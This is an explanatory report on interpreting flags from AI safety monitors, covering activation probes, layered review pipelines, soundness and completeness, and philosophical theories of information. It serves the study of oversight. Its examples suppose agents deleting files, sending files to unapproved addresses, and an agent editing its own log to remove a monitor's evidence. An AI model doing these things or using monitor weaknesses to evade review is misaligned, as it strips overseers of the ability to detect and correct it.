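# What a flag from an AI safety monitor tells us: information content, soundness and completeness

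## What does a monitor claim when it raises a flag?

An AI safety monitor is a person, program or model that watches an AI system and judges whether a particular event has happened, such as the system lying to its user or deleting files it had no permission to touch. A *flag*, or alarm, is the judgment that the event has happened. AI companies run these monitors on their products' traffic and on their own staff's use of models, because training alone does not reliably stop a model from misbehaving or from helping people who mean harm.

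According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation from 2026, "A flag indicates that the agent's actions need review." The flag alone is not proof that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. The system reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands. It checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when a mistake could do serious harm, such as when the agent moves sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells ordinary users that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, and that they can sometimes continue the chat after comparing the findings with what they wanted done. However, the error code that a developer's software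 receives is "misalignment_policy_violation", so a developer who sees only the code will think the monitor has established a violation.

### Four ways to read a flag

On the strongest reading, a flag means that the event happened. A single false alarm refutes this reading. A weaker reading is that the event *probably* happened. No single session can refute that, so someone has to investigate many flags and work out what share were right. That share depends heavily on how rare the event is.

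People can also take a flag as a forecast. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind developed to catch people asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. These monitors examine the user's request, so they can raise a flag before the model starts to answer. If someone reads the flag as a forecast of an attack, it is hard to check, because refusing to answer may prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. Google DeepMind avoids this difficulty because its monitors are meant to detect the harmful request itself, which already exists when they raise the flag.

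OpenAI reads a flag as a recommendation that someone review the session. People judge a recommendation by whether following it was worth the trouble, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has not shown that the flag was a mistake. This reading is safe for OpenAI but hard to test. If "needs review" means only "the monitor flagged it", then every flag is correct by definition, however badly the monitor works. To find out how good a monitor is, we have to name an *event*, something that either happened in the session or didn't, regardless of the monitor's verdict. For example, the event could be that the agent sent a file to an address the user had not approved. OpenAI's disclaimer mentions two possible events, a user violating a policy and an agent departing from its instructions, and the same flag could be right about one and wrong about the other.

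### What monitors look at

The simplest monitors check a record of the agent's actions against a fixed rule, such as "never delete a file before a person has approved it". *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) belongs to a branch of computer science that studies such monitors, with rules written as formulas about the order and timing of actions.

Few of the things that worry AI developers can be written as a formula, so much monitoring relies on trained models. Some are classifiers that sort users' requests and an AI model's responses according to a safety policy; *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers as examples. Others are language models that read another model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. The same paper cites Baker and colleagues (2025)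 as evidence that some misconduct is easier to catch by reading this text than by looking only at what the model does and produces.

A *probe* classifies a request using the language model's activations rather than the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes the request. Developers collect the activations for requests that they have already labelled harmful or harmless, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues test, the probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the products, averages the results over all the tokens in the request, and converts that average into a score between 0 and 1. The monitor flags the request if the score is above a threshold, written τ. The probe costs very little because the model has to compute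 its activations anyway, whereas checking everything with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill.

A flag means that the probe's graded score exceeded τ, the threshold the developers chose. Someone who receives only the flag cannot tell whether the score was just over the threshold or far beyond it.

Developers also combine monitors. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide cases where its score is very high or very low, and send the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination missed a smaller share of attacks than the language model did alone, with fewer than a tenth of the requests going to the language model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages for the company's internal traffic as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response. In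 such a system, "the monitor flagged it" is ambiguous unless one knows which stage raised the flag. A high probe score may only be a reason to run the next check, while the people at the last stage may intend their verdict as a finding of fact.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 agent sessions and the event occurs in 100 of them. It flags 90% of the sessions with the event and 1% of those without it. Each session then falls into one of four groups.

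| | Event occurred | Event did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 true flags | 9,999 false flags | 10,089 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 989,901 correct silences | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

*Silence* here means that the monitor examined a session and did not flag it. Real systems do not examine everything. For example, OpenAI's misalignment monitor does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces, so the lack of a flag on such a request is not a verdict.

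The people who run the monitor can see the row totals, 10,089 flags and 989,911 silences. To divide a row between the two columns, they need *ground truth*, which is whether the event actually occurred, established without the monitor. In this example, we assume the ground truth is known.

Four rates follow from the table:

- The *hit rate* is the share of real events that the monitor flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall or the true positive rate.
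- The *false alarm rate* is the share of sessions without the event that the monitor flags anyway: 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that correspond to real events: 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all sessions in which the event occurs: 100 out of 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. The false alarm rate is the 9,999 false flags divided by the number of sessions without the event, or 1%. The share of flags that are false is the same 9,999 divided by the total number of flags, or about 99%.

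Two further terms describe a monitor that never errs in a given direction. A monitor is *sound* if every flag corresponds to a real event, so that the table has no false flags. It is *complete* if every real event triggers a flag, so that the table has no misses. With F for "the monitor raises a flag" and E for "the event occurred", and with the arrow standing for "implies":

- soundness: F ⇒ E
- completeness: E ⇒ F

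The monitor in the example is neither sound nor complete. Both properties are all-or-nothing guarantees about every case the monitor could encounter, including those it has not encountered yet. A month without a false flag is encouraging but does not make the monitor sound.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve if one gives up the other. A monitor that never raises a flag is sound because it raises no false flags, but in the example it would miss all 100 events. A monitor that flags every session is complete, but it would raise 999,900 false flags. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* makes the same point with a bank that worries about card fraud and rejects every transaction, which stops all fraud but also prevents customers from paying for anything.

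Any probe of the kind that Google DeepMind uses can become either of these useless monitors. Its score always lies between 0 and 1, so it never flags when the threshold τ is 1 and always flags when τ is 0. As the developers lower τ, the monitor still flags everything it flagged before and may flag more, so neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate can fall. We therefore learn very little from a hit rate unless we also know the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

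### Why "sound" means opposite things in different fields

Readers who know these words from software engineering may have learned them with the meanings swapped, though people in that field also disagree about them. The University of Maryland's *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005) began with a discussion of soundness, and the programme paired two papers that used the word in opposite senses. Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, wanted researchers to look for "sound bugs", which can actually occur, and avoid "unsound bugs", which are false alarms. For Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, soundness meant being able to detect all possible errors of a certain class. If a tool reports one real bug and misses fifty, its report is sound in Godefroid's sense, but the tool is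 unsound under the definition used by Xie, Naik and colleagues.

The word "sound" comes from mathematical logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only valid statements. Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, extends this to software tools with a definition under which an analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth, and complete if the truth implies its claim. The definition fits both ways people use the word, which differ in what they take the claim to be. Some tools warn of races, which are bugs where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. If the claim is that the race is real, a sound tool gives no false warnings. A type checker examines a program's code for operations applied to the wrong kind of data. If it passes the program, the claim is that no such error will occur when the program runs, so a sound checker misses none.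 Smaragdakis observes that the claim is often only in the mind of the tool's user.

Program analysers that read code without running it are often verifiers, which means that their job is to certify the absence of errors. The claim on trial is "this program is safe", and an unsound verifier is one that passes a faulty program. Meyer uses the words in this way, with "sound" for an analysis that reports all errors and "complete" for one that reports only errors. A reader told him that he had them backwards. Meyer replied with a short derivation, which starts from the logician's definition:

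1. Soundness: if the analyser passes a program, the program has no error.
2. Turned round, this is the same as: if a program has an error, the analyser does not pass it.
3. The analyser rejects whatever it does not pass. So if a program has an error, the analyser rejects it.

The last line is the definition of a complete alarm. As Smaragdakis writes, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". The same steps turn completeness of the all-clear (every faultless program passes) into soundness of the alarm (every rejected program has a fault).

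The same mistake by the same tool can be called incompleteness or unsoundness, depending on how the tool is used. In Meyer's example, an analyser looks for dead code, the parts of a program that can never run, and wrongly reports that some live code is dead. If the tool advises programmers on style, this is a false alarm, and Meyer calls the tool incomplete. He calls it unsound if it is part of a compiler that deletes dead code to make programs faster, because the compiler then removes code the program needs.

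The equivalence between the usages holds for perfect tools but doesn't show how imperfect ones compare. In the running example, 989,901 of 989,911 silences are correct, or 99.999%, while the monitor flags 90% of events. Both figures would be 100% if there were no misses, and a seller could truthfully advertise either. The term "recall" can also cause confusion, because Meyer uses it for the share of passed cases that are free of errors, while in machine learning it means the hit rate.

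The derivation also assumes, in its third step, that the analyser rejects everything it does not pass. Many monitors can instead leave a case undecided. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, a monitor reads a growing record of events and may reach "yes", "no" or, so far, neither. The monitor is sound if it reaches "yes" only when every possible continuation of the record would satisfy the rule, and "no" only when none would. Under the rule against deleting files without approval, "no" is justified as soon as the agent deletes a file without approval, since nothing it does later can undo the breach. But "yes" is never justified while the agent can still delete files, because it might later delete one without approval. A monitor can therefore be sound in both verdicts and still leave cases undecided, so the absence of a verdict does not show that the rule will be satisfied.

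From here on, this report treats a flag as the claim that the event occurred, so "sound" means no false alarms and "complete" means no misses. This suits monitors that watch a system while it runs, since the flag is what triggers a review or stops the agent. It also matches how Smaragdakis says people usually speak of *dynamic* analyses, which examine a program by running it. Some writers use the terms differently, though. Xie and colleagues call dynamic analyses "unsound almost by definition", because they cover only the runs that someone has tried and so can miss errors in all the others. This report would call that a failure of completeness.

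## When does a flag carry the information that the event happened?

Soundness and completeness describe how a monitor behaves across every case it could encounter. A reviewer usually has one flag and wants to know whether it means the event happened in that session. Philosophers have asked the same question about smoke, fuel gauges and the alarm calls of monkeys. They disagree mainly about how strong the link between a signal and the world must be for the signal to carry information. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "means" in several ways.

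### Dretske's definition

The strictest answer comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who published it in a 1981 book and summarised it in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Let r be a signal, A a condition that may or may not hold, and k whatever the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that A holds if both of these are true:

- P(A | r, k) = 1, so A is certain given the signal and the background knowledge;
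- P(A | k) < 1, so A is not certain given the background knowledge alone.

A fuel gauge therefore carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain, not just 99% likely.

The background knowledge matters because two people can learn different things from the same signal. Suppose a flag carries the information that one of two agents deleted a database. An engineer who already knows the first agent was switched off at the time learns that the second agent did it. A colleague who doesn't know this learns only that one of them did.

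Dretske also requires the link to hold because of some lawful regularity. Two telephones might ring at the same moments all week by coincidence, but neither phone's ringing would carry information about the other's. Likewise, a monitor that raised three flags last month and was right each time may just have been lucky. Its flags carried the information that the events happened only if it would have stayed silent had the events not happened.

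This definition fits how we use "means" in "smoke means fire" when we intend that there is no smoke without fire. If there turns out to be no fire, we take back the claim that the smoke meant fire.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gives three reasons against any threshold below 1, even one like 0.9, which might seem more realistic. Two of the reasons use simple arithmetic.

The first concerns conjunctions. Suppose a flag makes it 0.9 probable that an agent copied a customer's file, and 0.9 probable that it deleted the original. With the threshold at 0.9, the flag carries both pieces of information. If the two acts are independent given the flag, the probability that the agent did both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold, so the flag does not carry the information that the agent did both. Dretske finds it unacceptable that a signal could carry two pieces of information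 but not their conjunction.

Chains of signals cause a similar problem. Dretske accepts what he calls the *xerox principle*: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy should be as good as the original. Suppose an analyst never sees a monitor's flags, only the entries they produce in an incident log. Given an entry, the probability that the monitor raised a flag is 0.9, because the logging software sometimes creates entries by mistake. Given a flag, the probability that the event happened is also 0.9. If mistaken entries never coincide with real events, and an entry gives no further information about the event once the flag is known, the probability of the event given an entry is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chain falls below the threshold even though both links meet it. With seven such links,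 the probability would be about 0.48. If the probability is 1 at every link, it is also 1 for the whole chain, whatever its length.

The remaining reason is that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, they don't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is. Likewise, he holds that someone with one lottery ticket in a million cannot know before the draw that it will lose. The monitor's silence in the running example is similar. About one silence in 99,000 occurs when there is a real event, and nothing about a particular silence shows that it isn't that one.

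Suppes (1983) replies to Dretske in *Probability and information*. He accepts the arithmetic of the first two arguments but denies that it counts against a lower threshold. He argues that people are rightly more sceptical of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises, and that information decays as it passes from one source to another, which people plan for. For monitors, Suppes has the stronger position. A chain of imperfect checks does lose reliability, and a definition that lets us calculate the loss is more useful than one on which no information entered the chain at all. The argument about knowledge is harder to dismiss, since a reviewer who wants to *know* that an agent broke a rule, perhaps because someone will lose their job over it, needs more than a high probability.

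### What the definition requires of a monitor

With F for a flag and E for the event, as before, a flag carries the information that the event happened if P(E | F, k) = 1 and P(E | k) < 1. The first condition means that the monitor raises no false flags in the circumstances that k describes. In other words, it is sound in those circumstances. (If there are infinitely many possible cases, a false flag could have probability zero and still be possible. Dretske's demand for a lawful link closes that gap.)

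The corresponding result for silence takes a few more steps. All the probabilities below are conditional on k.

1. Silence carries the information that no event occurred only if P(not E | not F) = 1.
2. It follows that P(E | not F) = 0: when the monitor is silent, the event has no chance of having occurred.
3. So the event and silence never occur together: P(E and not F) = 0.
4. For silence to be informative, it must not have been certain beforehand that no event would occur, so P(E) is above zero. We can therefore divide by it, which gives P(not F | E) = 0.
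5. Hence P(F | E) = 1. The hit rate is 100%, so the monitor is complete in these circumstances.

A monitor's flags can therefore be informative when its silence is not, and vice versa. Neither property is enough alone. A monitor that never flags can't provide any information through flags. If a monitor flags every session, it is never silent, and seeing a flag doesn't change the probability that the event happened.

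On Dretske's definition, neither the 90 true flags in the running example nor the 9,999 false ones carry the information that the event happened. Dretske defends a similar verdict about what people know. If Jimmy has a twin called Johnny, you can't know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come through the door, as long as it might have been Johnny, even if you correctly believe it is Jimmy.

The monitor's flags do carry other information. For example, a probe's flag carries the information that the score exceeded the threshold τ. A signal also carries whatever follows from its content. Dretske's example is that anything carrying the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Similarly, a monitor that is sound for "the agent sent a file to an unapproved address" is also sound for "the agent sent a file". Completeness carries over from the broader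 claim to the narrower one, since a monitor that catches every file transfer also catches every unapproved one. Developers can therefore make flags more informative by using them to support weaker claims. Even if a flag never settles whether a user is planning an attack, it might settle whether the request contained a certain piece of code.

### Which possibilities count

One objection to Dretske's standard is that hardly any signal meets it. Suppes uses the example of a Geiger counter, which another philosopher had used to illustrate the definition. Physicists expect any Geiger counter to give some false alarms and miss some particles. By Dretske's standard, their experiments would therefore convey no information about the particles, which Suppes calls absurd. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem and thinks it is the most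 damaging one for Dretske. Dretske's requirement of a lawful link makes the problem worse, because few of the correlations that people and animals rely on are laws of nature. He later dropped that requirement and asked only that something explain why the correlation persists, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

Dretske replies that people count too many possibilities. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere with it. If all of these counted, no instrument would ever convey any information. Similarly, he says, no refrigerator is ever empty if dust and air molecules count as things. When engineers calculate how much information an instrument transmits, they hold certain facts about it fixed and assign zero probability to the ways those facts might fail to hold. Dretske calls the fixed facts *channel conditions*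 and the possible failures *irrelevant alternatives*. He admits that deciding what is stable enough to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but he thinks our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature.

*The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates Dretske's account into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and uses the translation to spell out channel conditions and relevant alternatives. In this version, a flag carries the information that the event happened if the event occurs in every relevant possibility in which the monitor raises a flag. This condition replaces the requirement that the event have a probability of 1 given the flag, and how strict it is depends on which possibilities count as relevant.

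Developers can reasonably hold some things fixed when they interpret a monitor's flag, such as that the probe is reading the activations of the right model and that nobody has changed τ since the last test. They can't treat ordinary false alarms the same way. In Scarantino's doorbell example, we may ignore the possibility that a demon pressed the button, but we can't ignore the possibility that children pressed it and ran away, because children really do that. The monitor in the running example raises 9,999 false flags in a million sessions, so we can't ignore those either. Suppes adds that scientists since the eighteenth century have recognised errors that persist after every identifiable cause has been dealt with. When a trained classifier simply scores a harmless request too high, there is no part comparable to a spring that we could hold fixed.

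Unlike a boiler, which cannot tamper with its pressure gauge, an AI agent with permission to edit its own log could remove the evidence that a monitor needs. We can therefore treat an intact log as a channel condition, and ignore the possibility that it was altered, for some agents but not for others.

A channel condition has probability 1 before any signal arrives, so it fails the second half of Dretske's definition. No signal from that channel can therefore carry the information that the condition holds. If reviewers assume that the log is genuine, a flag based on the log can't carry the information that it is, so they need a separate check of the log.

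The probabilities also depend on which group of sessions we use to calculate them. Suppose that all 100 events occur among 50,000 sessions in which the agent could reach the internet. The monitor flags 90 of the events and 1% of the other 49,900 sessions, which is 499 false flags. In this group, 90 of 589 flags are right, or 15%, compared with 0.9% across all million sessions. A flag on one of these sessions belongs to both groups, so either probability could apply to it. If we kept narrowing the group until it held only the session in question, the probability would be 1 for every true flag and 0 for every false one, but we would need to know already whether the event had happened to tell which applied. In Dretske's definition, what the receiver already knows, k, determines which group to use, so we have to specify the receiver when we state what a flag means.

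### Information as a change in probability

Many philosophers have responded by dropping the demand for certainty. The natural way to measure the information in a signal, according to Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, is by how far the signal changes probabilities. His account of a signal's content is a list, or vector, with one number for each state the world might be in. Each number is the logarithm, to base 2, of the state's probability given the signal divided by its probability without it:

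⟨ log₂ [P(S₁ | r) / P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂ | r) / P(S₂)], … ⟩

A positive number means the signal makes the state more likely, a negative number means it makes the state less likely, and zero means no change. Each increase of 1 doubles the probability. The running example has two states, and we can work out the vectors from the monitor's four outcomes given earlier.

| State | Probability beforehand | Probability after a flag | Log ratio for a flag | Probability after silence | Log ratio for silence |
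|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurred | 0.01% | 0.892% | +6.48 | 0.00101% | −3.31 |
| No event | 99.99% | 99.108% | −0.013 | 99.99899% | +0.00013 |

The content of a flag is ⟨+6.48, −0.013⟩. A flag multiplies the probability of the event by about 89 and barely lowers the probability of no event. If the monitor were sound, a flag would reduce the probability of no event to zero, which Skyrms writes as minus infinity, and the vector would be ⟨+13.29, −∞⟩. If the monitor were complete, the first entry in the vector for silence would be minus infinity. Dretske's kind of information is the extreme case of Skyrms's, in which a signal rules out a state.

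Skyrms applies the same measure to what the receiver will do. If a flag always stops the agent, it carries information about whether the agent will be stopped as well as about the event.

Scarantino builds on this account and finds two faults in it. The list of numbers doesn't show which state each number belongs to, though Skyrms could easily add that. More seriously, the list omits each state's final probability. If a flag had raised the event's probability from 1.1% to 98%, the entry for the event would still be +6.48, but a reviewer would treat that flag very differently.

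Scarantino therefore separates two ideas that Dretske's definition combines. A signal carries *incremental information* about a condition if it changes the condition's probability at all, given some background data. Its *overall support* for the condition is the condition's probability after the signal. The full content of a signal gives both figures for every state. In the running example, a flag gives the event strong incremental support (+6.48) but very weak overall support (0.9%). The distinction goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who noticed in 1950 that "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean either that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable or that it makes it more probable than before. People who argue about whether a flag "means anything" often have these two different meanings in mind.

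A flag carries incremental information about the event whenever the hit rate differs from the false alarm rate, because the flag then changes the event's probability. A monitor that flags 1.1% of sessions with the event and 1% of those without it meets this condition, although its flags raise the probability only from 0.0100% to 0.0110%. If the hit rate were below the false alarm rate, a flag would be evidence against the event. So the claim that a monitor's flags "carry information about" deception or sabotage may be true even if the monitor is nearly worthless. The claim becomes useful when it comes with numbers, which information theory can summarise in a single figure, the average information in bits.

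Scarantino accepts, as Dretske would not, that a belief based on incremental information need not be knowledge, because the information can support a false conclusion. The information a signal carries also depends on the background data, but once those are fixed, it is as objective as any other matter of evidence. This account fits what someone means by "those dark clouds mean rain" if they would not be astonished to see it stay dry.

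### Would the monitor have stayed silent otherwise?

Probabilities describe groups of sessions, but an investigator may care about a single session. As Scarantino recounts, Cohen and Meskin (2006) kept the idea that a signal would not have occurred without the condition it is about, but dropped Dretske's requirement that a law guarantee this. On their counterfactual account, which does not depend on the receiver's background knowledge, a flag carries information about an event if the monitor would not have raised the flag had the event not occurred. They add that it must have been possible for the event not to occur, since otherwise this condition would be trivially true.

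Suppose a monitor flags two sessions, and in each one an agent did send a secret file to a stranger. The monitor raised the first flag because of the transfer. It raised the second because the word "exploit" appeared in an unrelated comment, and it would have done so even if the agent had sent nothing. On the counterfactual account, only the first flag carries information about the transfer, which matches what an investigator means by asking whether a flag was about the breach. Under Dretske's definition, neither flag carries that information if the monitor ever raises false flags, and Scarantino's definition gives the transfer the same probability for both flags, unless the background data include why the monitor raised each one.

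To test whether a flag carries the information that the event happened, one has to check whether the monitor would still raise it in the most similar situation without the event. This is often a near miss, such as a session in which the agent sent the same file to an approved address. A false alarm rate of 1% across all sessions is little guide to the rate on near misses, which may well be the hardest cases for the monitor. Developers could find out more by editing the event out of real sessions and rerunning the monitor.

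Demir (2008) objected that the account violates the conjunction principle, which Dretske had wanted to protect, because a signal could carry the information that B and the information that C without carrying the information that both hold. The objection relies on the nearest situation in which B and C are both false. Cohen and Meskin replied that this is the wrong situation to examine, and they are right on the usual way of evaluating counterfactuals. "B and C" is false if either one fails, so the situation to examine is the nearest in which at least one fails. That is either the nearest situation in which B fails or the nearest in which C fails, and the signal is absent from both.

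Backup systems are a more awkward case for the counterfactual account. Suppose a second, faulty rule would have flagged the session if the first rule had found nothing. The flag would then have appeared with or without the event, so on this account it carries no information about the event, even though the first rule detected the event correctly. Anyone who thinks the flag does carry information here has a reason to prefer an account based on probabilities.

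### How a flag can be false

On none of the accounts so far can a flag be false, although the term "false alarm" suggests that it can. Dretske holds that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. On Skyrms's account, a flag can raise the probability of an event that didn't happen, which he calls misinformation, and the monitor in the running example does this 9,999 times. Even then the vector is not false, because it describes a rise from 0.01% to 0.9%, and 0.9% is the correct figure for flagged sessions as a group, including those in which the event didn't happen.

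The philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 distinction between *natural* and *non-natural* meaning explains the difficulty. Smoke means fire in the natural sense, and natural meaning cannot be false, while words have non-natural meaning and can misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) illustrates the difference with two sentences: "Smoke means fire" is about what smoke indicates, while "'Smoke' means smoke" is about what a word stands for. Flags have features of both kinds of meaning. The error code "misalignment_policy_violation", which OpenAI sends to developers, has a meaning in English however often the monitor is wrong. A bare red light has no wording, but people still call it a false alarm when nothing has happened.

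Skyrms rejects Grice's division and says that all meaning is natural meaning. On his account, a signal that rules out at least one state expresses the proposition that one of the remaining states obtains. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proves that such a proposition can never be false. A flag expresses "the event occurred" only if it rules out "no event", so the monitor must never raise a flag without the event. If probabilities are frequencies, as Skyrms assumes, a single false flag would break that condition, and the monitor's flags would not express "the event occurred" at all. One could relax the rule and let a flag express "the event occurred" when the probability of "no event" falls to, say, 0.01. Birch declines because this would mean giving up the conjunction and xerox principles. It also wouldn't help the monitor in the running example, where the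 probability of "no event" after a flag is still 0.99.

Birch's own solution draws on game-theoretic models of signalling, in which a population can settle into a *separating equilibrium*, a stable state where each signal goes with exactly one state of the world. Birch defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual state. We can apply this to monitors by treating each possible monitor as a point given by its hit rate and false alarm rate. Two points separate the states perfectly. At (100%, 0%), the monitor flags all the events and nothing else, and at (0%, 100%), it flags everything except the events. Our monitor, at (90%, 1%), is much nearer to the first, so on this account a flag means that the event happened, even though 9,999 of the flags are false.

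Birch concedes that "nearest" can be hard to define precisely. One might measure the distance by how much behaviour would have to change or by how long the change would take, and the two measures can give different results. In some models no separating equilibrium exists, and one has to ask what small change to the model would create such an equilibrium.

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish *informational content*, which is the list of probabilities given the signal, from *functional content*, which depends on why the signal stays in use. In their example, a vervet monkey sees a snake and makes a certain call, and the others run into the trees. The monkeys still make the call and respond to it because doing so has been useful when there was a snake. The functional content of the call is therefore "Snake!", even if snakes are rare and many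 calls are false alarms.

The calculation has three steps. The first is to find the payoff each party would get from the receiver's best fixed policy if there were no signals. The second is to work out, for each state, how far the response to the signal beats that baseline for both parties, counting the gain as zero if it doesn't. The third is to weight each gain by the probability of the state given the signal, and scale the results to add up to 1.

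We can do this for a monitor if we treat its developers, who keep useful monitors and replace the rest, as the process that maintains the system. Suppose that reviewing a session subtracts 1 unit from the score, catching a real event adds 1,000, and not reviewing scores 0. Without a monitor, reviewing every session would lose 0.9 units per session on average, so the best fixed policy is to review none, which gives a baseline of 0. Reviewing a true flag gains 999 units, while reviewing a false flag loses 1. Reviewing a flagged session therefore beats the baseline only if the event occurred, so the flag's functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "the event occurred". Its informational content is ⟨0.009, 0.991⟩. Reviewing a flagged session gains about 7.9 units on average, so developers would keep the monitor even though 99% of its flags are false.

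Shea and colleagues use the distinction to explain deception. In one of their models, all high-quality male animals and some low-quality ones send a costly signal of high quality. Given the signal, high and low quality are equally likely. The signal rules out neither, so on Skyrms's account it expresses no substantive proposition. But females gain from mating with a male that signals only if he is of high quality, so the signal's functional content is "high quality". A low-quality male that sends the signal and gets to mate as a result has deceived the female.

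Earlier philosophers often explained false content as a malfunction. Birch objects that a sender can work perfectly and still send a false signal because it benefits from deceiving the receiver. A monitor that is working as intended will also raise many false flags, without any deceit, if its developers set τ low because a miss would be far worse than a wasted review.

The two solutions give different answers when people find an unexpected use for a monitor. A company might build a monitor to detect deceptive answers but keep it because it turns out to be good at finding broken software. A flag's functional content would then be closer to "something is broken" than to "the model deceived the user", whatever the monitor is called. If the reviewers ignore every flag, the flags keep their informational content but have no functional content, because Shea and colleagues require the receiver to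 respond to the signal in some distinctive way.

If a flag can have false content, we also need to say which event it is about when several could trigger it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is hardest for states that nobody can observe directly. Still, functional content best explains why we say that a fire alarm "means fire" even when the smoke is from a toaster. In that sense a flag can mean that the event happened when it didn't, so its meaning is not evidence that the event happened.

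### Which flag belongs to which session

A flag must also be connected to a particular session before we can use it as evidence about that session. Dretske mentions two rooms that are both at 72°F. The thermometer in the first room carries information only about that room, although its reading is correct for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logician Jon Barwise's theory of *information channels*, which centres on such connections. A channel is a relation between situations that lets us learn about one from the other. The theory separates which situations a channel connects from what we may infer across the connection, two matters we tend to confuse when we work with probabilities.

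Let x be the situation at the monitor and y the situation in an agent's session. A *constraint* links types of situation, such as "if the monitor raises a flag, the event occurred". Barwise's Soundness Axiom gives the condition under which a channel c supports a constraint:

c supports "φ → ψ" if and only if, for all x and y, whenever c connects x to y and x is of type φ, y is of type ψ.

If φ is "the monitor raises a flag" and ψ is "the event occurred", this is soundness restricted to the sessions that the channel connects. The axiom allows no exceptions, so one false flag on a connected session shows that the channel does not support the constraint.

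An inference from a flag can therefore fail in two ways. The constraint may not hold, because the monitor raises false flags, or it may hold while the channel does not connect this flag to this session. For example, a logging fault may have attached the flag to the wrong session. Or two copies of an agent may be doing the same task while the monitor watches only one of them, in which case even a perfectly reliable flag on that copy doesn't justify a conclusion about the other. These failures need different repairs, since retraining the monitor won't fix a mislabelled log.

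Channels can also be combined, which recovers the xerox principle. If one channel supports the inference from a log entry to a flag, and another supports the inference from that flag to the event, then anyone who follows both connections may infer the event from the entry. Both connections have to involve the same flag. If an entry refers to "a flag on this account" without identifying which one, it doesn't support this inference, even if every flag the monitor raises is correct.

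A developer whose monitor raises false flags on some sessions can describe a narrower channel that excludes them. Suppose the monitor is sound for English sessions with a complete log but sometimes raises false flags on others. A flag then supports the inference to the event in a channel limited to complete English sessions, but not in the wider channel. This handles Dretske's irrelevant alternatives more openly than setting the probability of trouble to zero, because the developer has to say which sessions are excluded. It also adds a condition that everyday talk about what a flag "means" leaves out, which is that the flag means the event happened *for sessions of this kind*. Before relying on the flag, the reviewer has to establish from other evidence that the session is of that kind.

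## How likely is a flag to be right, and how much does it tell us?

If we know which session a flag belongs to, and someone has measured the monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate on sessions of that kind, we can calculate how probable the event is given the flag. This probability is often surprisingly low, even for a good monitor, because it also depends on how rare the event is.

### From a flag to a probability

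Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given the event into the probability of the event given a flag. It is easiest to use with *odds*, which are the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it didn't. In the running example, 100 sessions contain the event and 999,900 do not, so the odds before any flag are 1 to 9,999. With E for the event and F for a flag, as before:

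1. P(E | F) = P(F | E) × P(E) / P(F)
2. P(not E | F) = P(F | not E) × P(not E) / P(F)
3. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F) and leaves

odds of E after a flag = odds of E before × P(F | E) / P(F | not E)

The last fraction is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. For our monitor it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. A flag multiplies the odds by 90, from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111. That is a probability of about 0.9%, which matches the precision we found earlier by counting flags.

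For half the flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9,999. With a hit rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or 90 false flags in the million sessions instead of 9,999. Improving the hit rate barely helps. A monitor that caught all 100 events but kept its 1% false alarm rate would have a likelihood ratio of 100, and just under 1% of its flags would be right.

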